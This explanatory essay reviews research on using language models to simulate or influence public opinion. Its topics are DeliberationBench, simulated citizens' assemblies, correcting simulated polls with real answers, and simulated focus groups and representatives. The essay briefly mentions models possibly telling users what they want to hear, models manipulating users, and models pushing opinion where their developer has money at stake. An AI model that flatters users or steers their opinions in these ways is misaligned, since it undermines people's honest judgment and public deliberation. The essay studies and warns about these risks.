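DeliberationBench, a benchmark built by Hewitt and colleagues, uses the results of four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. The researchers had 4,088 Americans rate policy proposals from 0 to 10, chat with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, and then rate the proposals again. The 65 proposals spanned 12 topics. Half of the topics were about chatbots, and the others included taxes, benefits, climate and voting. Three quarters of the participants discussed the proposals with the model, while a control group talked to it about travel. The policy conversations averaged about 10 minutes.

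Average opinion on the proposals tended to shift in the same direction as in the deliberative polls. There was no sign of this in the control group, so the effect seems to come from discussing the policies. But disagreement among participants didn't fall as it had in the deliberative polls.

| Change on the 0-to-10 scale | Deliberative polls | Conversations with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of opinions, US policy proposals | −0.13 | +0.11 |
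| Standard deviation of opinions, chatbot proposals | −0.13 | +0.10 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | −0.31 | +0.03 |

The increase in standard deviation did not differ significantly from the change in the control group (p = 0.07), so the conversations may not have caused it. The evidence that the conversations failed to bring people together is stronger than the evidence that they drove people apart.

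Two interventions can shift average opinion by the same amount but affect disagreement differently. Suppose two people rate a policy 2 and 8. If a chatbot moves each of them up by one point, the average rises by 1 and they remain 6 points apart. If deliberation moves only the first person, from 2 to 4, the average also rises by 1, but they end up 4 points apart. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, which a political opponent is less likely to do.

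Real people gave all the ratings in DeliberationBench, so it measures how models influence people, not how well models simulate them. A model could do well on it without being able to predict anyone's opinion, or could predict opinions accurately and still manipulate its users.

Hewitt and colleagues advise developers not to train models to score well on the benchmark. A model could produce the same changes of opinion as deliberation by much worse means, and different changes could sometimes be justified, for example if the model gave users better information than the poll's briefing did. The benchmark is more useful as a warning. If a model pushes opinion in the opposite direction from deliberation, especially on a question where its developer has money at stake, someone should find out why.

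### The simulated assembly in *Utility Engineering*

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue that language models have fairly consistent preferences, some of them objectionable. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. The researchers propose replacing such preferences with those of a citizens' assembly, because assemblies choose members by lot, let each member contribute, and aim for a balanced and informed consensus on contested moral issues.

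They simulated the assembly instead of convening one:

1. They took 373 possible outcomes and paired them to make 12,746 questions, each asking which of two outcomes is better. The outcomes used across the study range from a national carbon tax to receiving a kayak.
2. For each question, they drew six profiles from US census data, giving age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, income, marital status and state. They made each person a Democrat or a Republican at random.
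3. Llama-3.3-70B voted as each of the six people. If four chose the first outcome, the target for that question was 67%.
4. They trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to choose each outcome with a probability equal to its share of the vote.

The last step is much like the training that Suh and colleagues used, except that their targets were real people's survey answers.

The smaller model agreed with the panel's majority on 73.2% of the 2,550 questions held back for testing before it was trained, and on 90.6% afterwards. Mazeika and colleagues also report that its political bias was visibly lower after training.

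This is good evidence that the model learned the preferences it was trained on. The test was fairly easy, though. Each outcome appeared in about 55 training questions on average, so the test mostly involved new pairings of familiar outcomes.

Six votes per question is also very few. If 60% of the public prefers the first outcome, six people chosen at random will give it a majority only 54% of the time, tie 28% of the time, and favour the other outcome 18% of the time. Much of this noise should average out over thousands of overlapping questions, but errors that all the personas share won't.

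### The circularity objection

The main problem is that the personas share errors, because one model cast all their votes. Suppose 60% of real people prefer an outcome but 85% of the personas do. An AI system that learns perfectly from the personas will choose that outcome 85% of the time. It will also get a perfect score on a test that uses the same personas' votes, so the test can't reveal the mistake. Such mistakes are likely, given how often simulated groups misrepresent real ones.

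The researchers' choices also shaped the votes. Among real Americans, party correlates with race, religion and region, but the researchers assigned it at random, which made Black Republicans as common as Black Democrats. They also left out independents. The prompt told Democratic personas not to assume far-left views and Republican personas not to assume moderate ones. These instructions may have been meant to offset the model's left-wing lean, but they push both groups to the right. The fall in political bias could therefore come from the even split between parties and the wording of the prompt, and may be weak evidence of what Americans prefer.

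A second objection is that the panel never deliberated. The personas received no briefing or arguments and voted without hearing from one another. The prompt told them to take their "personal biases" into account, whereas an assembly gives people a chance to reconsider theirs. The procedure is a small simulated poll, so the case for assemblies, which depends on informed discussion, doesn't apply to it.

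Adding a discussion wouldn't necessarily help, since Jang and colleagues found that simulated citizens reached much the same views whether or not they heard one another. *Artificial Utopia* (2025) raises the related and unsolved problem of whether models, which learn from the text of existing cultures, can represent the change in values that an assembly might bring about.

The best reply is that the method doesn't depend on the simulation. Mazeika and colleagues call it preliminary and hope that others will improve the simulated assembly. A developer could keep the training and replace the simulated votes with real ones. Until then, the alternative is whatever preferences a model picks up in training, which nobody chose, and even a flawed panel drawn from the census might be closer to the public. The process also isn't completely circular, because telling a model to answer in the roles of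 many different people produces different votes from asking it directly.

This is a reasonable defence of the experiment as a demonstration. But the researchers could have tested whether the panel is closer to the public than the untrained model is by putting a few hundred of the same questions to real people. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the training moved the model closer to the public or further away on a given issue.

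Cost isn't a strong reason to simulate either. The panel cast about 76,000 votes, twice as many as the 1,002 participants in Collective Constitutional AI cast. At the same rate, about 2,000 people could have given each question six votes. They wouldn't have deliberated either, but their votes would have been real. An assembly couldn't fully deliberate on 12,746 questions, so it would have to settle general principles or a small number of difficult cases, and someone would still have to work out what those imply for the rest.

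### Who gets to decide?

An accurate simulation would still leave the developer in charge. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article on the *California Law Review*'s website, makes this objection to the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. The constitution gives Anthropic the final say, and the article argues that the more thorough such a document is, the more it seems to settle questions that should stay open to public debate.

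The objection also applies to exercises with real people, because the company usually chooses the questions and decides which answers to act on. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) calls for a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. The proposal concerns how fast AI should develop, but the same independence would matter for an assembly on a model's values. Real participants can reject the way a company has framed a question, and can complain publicly if it ignores their answer. With simulated participants, a company that dislikes the result can change the prompt and run the vote again.

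## What can simulated answers be used for?

Simulated answers are most useful where real people can catch the mistakes before anyone acts on them. Survey designers can use them to find faults in a draft questionnaire, and assemblies and campaigns can use them to look for arguments they have missed. Pollsters can correct a simulated percentage with a small real survey, though this saves few interviews. These uses don't justify replacing polls with simulations, which some critics would oppose even if the simulations were accurate.

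### Correcting a simulation with real answers

Suppose a pollster builds personas for a whole population, and 70% of them support a policy. The pollster then surveys 200 real people chosen at random from that population. Of these people, 55% support the policy, compared with 68% of their personas. The simulation is therefore 13 points too high for the people surveyed, and subtracting this error from the overall figure gives

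70 − (68 − 55) = 57%.

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. Broska and colleagues (2025) use the term "mixed-subjects design" for a study that combines human and simulated answers this way. If the 200 people are a random sample, the correction removes the model's bias on average, however bad the model is. It doesn't remove bias in the survey itself. If the policy's supporters are more willing than its opponents to answer pollsters, the corrected figure will usually be too high as well.

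Rearranging the sum shows why the method saves few interviews:

55 + (70 − 68) = 57%.

The 55% comes from the real survey. In the simulation, the full set of personas is 2 points more favourable than the personas of the people surveyed, which suggests that the survey may have reached slightly too few supporters by chance. How much the pollster should adjust the estimate depends on r, the correlation between people's answers and those of their personas. If r is 0.3, the pollster should add only about a third of the 2 points, for an estimate of 55.6%. Adding all 2 points would make the estimate less precise than ignoring the simulation, because the personas' errors would add more noise than the adjustment removed.

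With the best weighting and an unlimited number of personas,

effective sample size = n / (1 − r²),

where n is the number of real people.

| Correlation (r) | 200 people are as informative as | Margin of error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 6.9 |
| 0.2 | 208 | 6.8 |
| 0.3 | 220 | 6.6 |
| 0.44 | 248 | 6.2 |
| 0.7 | 392 | 4.9 |
| 0.9 | 1,053 | 3.0 |

Peng and colleagues' digital twins and the European Social Survey personas reached correlations of only 0.20 to 0.28, and the European personas' attributes allowed a correlation of at most 0.44. At a correlation of 0.3, personas are worth about 20 extra interviews, no matter how many are used. The correlation would be much higher for presidential approval, but a pollster could get most of the gain on that question without a language model, by weighting the sample to the right mix of parties.

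Slides published by the National Academies give a similar figure for research on diet, where adding 10,000 simulated answers to 100 human ones increases precision by about 15%. That gain would correspond to a correlation of about 0.36 between the simulated and human answers.

The correction also applies only to the question and population in the survey. If the 200 people include three Black Republicans, a corrected estimate for Black Republicans depends on those three answers. The correction requires answers from real people, and a pollster who uses a cheap opt-in panel may be getting answers written by AI instead. Courtney Kennedy of the Pew Research Center calculates that someone using five AI accounts to complete opt-in surveys could earn $30,000 a month. The same method would earn about $22 a month on Pew's panel, which people can't sign up for and which sends each member fewer than two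 surveys a month.

### Testing a draft questionnaire

Survey designers normally try out new questions on a few people first. Some of the faults they look for have little to do with what the public thinks. A question about the cost of running a car, for example, should appear only to people who have said they own one. To check this, a designer needs respondents who give many combinations of answers, and it doesn't matter whether those combinations are common.

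*Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the least risky uses of simulated respondents. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues wrote the report as a task force for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the field's main professional body in the United States. They suggest that simulated respondents could also help find ambiguous wording and questionnaires that take too long.

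Choosing which questions to ask is harder, because it requires some idea of how people will answer. A questionnaire has limited space, so a designer wants to drop questions that nearly everyone will answer the same way and keep those that distinguish between groups. Bafna and colleagues designed their Baltimore test with this task in mind, and registered GPT-4.1's predictions before the 2026 survey began. The task only requires the model to rank the questions correctly, which it did fairly well for average answers.

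Ten of the 22 questions had appeared in the 2024 survey, so some of the results could have been in GPT-4.1's training data. But excluding those ten raised the rank correlation for average answers from 0.71 to 0.80, so memorization probably doesn't explain the correlation.

The model's ranking of the questions by how much answers varied matched the real ranking too weakly to pass the registered test, but two versions fine-tuned on earlier surveys passed, with correlations of 0.43 and 0.44. On 20 of the 22 questions, the distribution of simulated answers differed significantly from the real one. For example, every simulated resident said they never cycled.

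GPT-4.1 was also better at predicting which of two groups would score higher than at predicting the size of the gap. For Black and white residents, it got the direction right on 86% of questions but ranked the questions by gap size no better than chance. Its predictions would have been little help to a designer looking for the questions that most divide the two groups.

Simulated people also know too much, which is a more basic problem. GPT-4.1 predicted that 4% of residents would know nothing about Homeland, a Baltimore neighbourhood, but 56% of real residents said they knew nothing about it. Survey designers test questions partly to find out whether people know enough to answer them, and a simulation is likely to miss it when they don't.

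Bafna and colleagues suggest using simulated answers to shortlist questions, then spending the budget for real interviews on that shortlist. This is sensible, but they haven't yet tested whether it produces better questionnaires than a small pilot with real people. Few questionnaire designers would have as many earlier answers from each resident to build personas from as they did. Huang, Sepulvado and colleagues (2024) ran an earlier test on open-ended questions, which are expensive to try out on people, and stated their conclusion in their title, *LLMs Do Not Respond like Survey Respondents*.

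### Finding arguments and absent perspectives

Some scholars of deliberation have proposed running simulated discussions alongside real ones, to help people deliberate without making the decision for them. A trainee facilitator could practise on simulated participants, interrupting the discussion and seeing how it continues. In an emergency such as a new epidemic, officials could generate a discussion of possible restrictions within minutes and send a summary to the affected communities, giving them something concrete to criticise.

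Uses like these don't require accurate percentages. A simulated shop owner's objection to a parking charge can be good whether 5% or 50% of real shop owners share it, and the people discussing the charge can judge it for themselves.

In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tried this in a three-day assembly where 19 university students discussed how to make their campus more sustainable. The students had volunteered, and most already cared about the environment. In an earlier assembly, students had tried to play absent people themselves and found it difficult.

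The delegates first spent half an hour in small groups, drafting questions for a panel of experts while a program transcribed their discussion. A language model then proposed three people whom the decisions might affect, each with a short biography. When the group picked one, the model listed what that person might disagree with and what the discussion had left out. The personas were often local business owners worried about costs, and at least two groups later recommended questions about small businesses.

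Delegates rated the tool highest for starting discussion of missing perspectives. They were less impressed by the questions it wrote, which some found too general. After the first day, delegates reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them about sustainability, but they had spent much of that day in other discussions. Without a control group, we don't know whether a facilitator asking "Who isn't here, and what would they say?" would have worked as well.

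One delegate worried that the tool could become "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices", and suggested listing the missing points without inventing people to make them. This would also avoid some of the misportrayal that Wang and colleagues found when models spoke as members of a demographic group. Other delegates liked the biographies because they made the concerns feel real. But a vivid biography may lead people to think they have heard from a business owner when they have heard only a model's guess. A list of missing points is safer when the group could still invite an actual business owner.

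### Representing one person

A more ambitious use is to have a model take part in group decisions on behalf of a particular person. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025). They used records of groups of three to five people in the UK looking for common ground on questions such as whether to adopt a universal basic income. Each person wrote an opinion, a separate model drafted a statement the group might accept, each person criticised the draft, and the model revised it. A digital representative would write one person's opinion and criticism for them.

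Jarrett and colleagues propose judging a representative by its effect on the outcome rather than by whether it copies a person's exact words. By their test, a representative is as good as the person if replacing one with the other leaves people's average satisfaction with the final decision unchanged. They argue that requiring the same words is too strict, because different words can have the same effect on the outcome, but can also be too lenient, because small differences may build up over several rounds.

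This definition fits the purpose, but a careless test of it would be easy to pass. If a committee of nine votes 7 to 2, a representative who wrongly switches one of the seven votes doesn't change the outcome. Jarrett and colleagues therefore take the worst result over a set of decision procedures, so the strictness of the test depends on which procedures and cases it includes. They report that training models for this role is feasible, which is a weaker claim than that people could safely rely on them.

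In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues describe AI agents that deliberate with one another on behalf of their users, and warn that the resulting design problems are poorly understood. Pohl and colleagues found that models given a person's real opinion still fail to predict which arguments will change that person's mind, which is likely to be one of these problems.

### Simulated focus groups

Campaigns use focus groups, usually of six to ten people, to hear how voters talk about an issue and to try out messages. In *Fake Plastic Voters*, Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) treat these as two different tasks. They argue that a campaign should always talk to real people to learn how voters make sense of politics, because simulated ones tend to agree too readily, slip out of character and leave out minority views. Novelli adds in an interview with Karpas (*Here Come the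 Synthetic Voters*, 2026) that models are poor at reproducing outliers, who can change everyone else's mind.

For comparing messages, they would allow simulation, with stricter conditions as the cost of a mistake rises:

| What the campaign will use the result for | Minimum they recommend |
|---|---|
| Internal brainstorming | Invented personas, or personas built from voter data |
| Limited, reversible decisions, such as scheduling | Personas built from voter data, with a check by real people where possible |
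| Costly decisions, such as paid advertising | Personas checked by real people, plus a separate human test before the campaign acts |

In their example, a party has three messages for swing voters. In the simulation, message A ranks first but raises doubts about its credibility, and message C attracts little interest. The party then holds three focus groups with real swing voters before investing in any message. The table requires less than this for a limited decision, so their example suggests they would rather err on the side of asking people.

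They based these rules on existing research and principles of risk regulation, and didn't test whether campaigns that follow them make better decisions. But the distinction they draw fits the evidence. GPT-4 predicted the relative effects of messages in survey experiments about as well as human forecasters did, while simulated discussions have been much less realistic. A campaign would still need to be careful when its messages are similar, because small differences between simulated effects could come from the prompt.

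Novelli and colleagues also raise two problems that better models wouldn't solve. Factions within a party could keep running simulations until one supports their position, which is much easier than repeating a real focus group. And if strategists always choose simulations that take hours over research with real voters that takes weeks, they may lose the ability to interpret real voters, for example to tell polite agreement from enthusiasm. The second problem is speculative, but it resembles what happens to other skills after automation. Greenwood (2026) also expresses doubts in *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters*, an article in the trade magazine *Campaigns & Elections*, accepting that simulated voters may offer some useful predictions but considering them fundamentally different from people.

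### Should simulations replace surveys?

Supporters of replacement point out that simulation is fast and cheap, while fewer and fewer people answer polls. The Ash Center at Harvard adds that a campaign can ask a model questions nobody has discussed before, generate answers from groups too small to poll well, and immediately ask simulated voters to explain their answers. Since pollsters already use statistics to make up for people who don't answer, simulation can look like an extension of that practice.

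Simulating answers saves less money than it appears to, however. Bang and colleagues found that the best model they tested was as accurate as a random sample of 23 people. At Verasight's price of about $4.50 per interview, 23 interviews would cost roughly $100. A properly random sample costs much more, but a simulation that costs hundreds of dollars isn't obviously a bargain. Simulation would save more for populations that are expensive to reach, but Rothschild and colleagues suspect that models are least accurate for those populations.

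Nonresponse isn't a clear reason to use simulated answers either. Ordinary statistical adjustments start from real answers and rest on explicit assumptions, whereas nobody can inspect how a language model fills the gaps. Rothschild and colleagues therefore consider it riskier to fill gaps in a survey with simulated answers than to test a questionnaire with them, and riskiest of all to replace human respondents entirely.

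The AAPOR report doesn't rule out every future use of simulated answers, and AAPOR published it without necessarily endorsing its opinions. The report recommends that anyone using AI in a survey disclose what the AI did, how many humans answered, and how people checked the results. It also avoids the term "synthetic sample", because nobody has sampled anything. 50+1 (2026), a site that averages polls, refuses to include simulated ones. It cites a release that looked like a poll until a note at the bottom explained that the company Aaru had questioned computer programs, not people.

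NORC's *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents* likewise argues that trustworthy research still needs high-quality data from people. NORC and Pew both run survey panels, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but Pew reached it after its own digital twins performed badly. Kennedy says Pew would keep interviewing people even if AI became more accurate, because asking people for their views is the point of polling. She adds that leaders learn from polls what hardships people face, and may miss what is happening if they assume AI can already supply that information.

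Simulated opinion also risks influencing real opinion. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies campaigns at Syracuse University, told Karpas that political leaders might ask AI what the public thinks and then repeat the answer to the public. People often take cues from their party's leaders, so an inaccurate simulation could shift opinion toward its own result, and a later poll would then seem to confirm it.

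### An accurate prediction still gives nobody a say

Even if a model could predict every vote in an election, hardly anyone would want to cancel the election. Voting lets people decide the result, change their minds at the last moment and remove a government that ignores them, and an accurate prediction gives them none of this power.

Lazar and Manuali (2024) make a broader version of this argument in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*. They say some parts of the democratic process are valuable in themselves and not just for the decisions they produce, so a machine that reached the same decisions could not fully replace them. They add that because people disagree deeply and have unequal power, they need fair and transparent procedures that the losing side can accept. Lazar and Manuali would keep language models well away from formal decisions, but they think models could help people find information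 and hold leaders to account.

The strongest reply is that polls, unlike elections, don't decide anything. A survey of 1,000 people leaves out more than 99.99% of American adults, and those it includes don't control how leaders use their answers. If polls are valuable because they inform leaders, an equally accurate simulation would be just as valuable, and it could cover many questions that no pollster can afford to ask. People are also absent from most decisions that affect them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* gives the example of a tenants' committee considering a rent increase. For someone who can't attend, an AI representative may be better than no voice.

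This reply works well against the claim that every simulation is undemocratic. A city council that simulates reactions to a draft policy before consulting residents takes nothing away from them. But the reply assumes that the simulation is accurate, and the only way to check this is to keep asking people, especially about new issues and after major events. Real respondents can also surprise the pollster by saying that they don't understand the question, that none of the options fits, or that they care more about something else. Although few people take part in any one poll, a random sample gives everyone a chance of being asked.

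The reply is stronger for personal representatives than for personas, because someone who appoints an AI representative can give it instructions, read what it said and dismiss it. A persona built from census data represents people who never agreed to it and will probably never know it exists.
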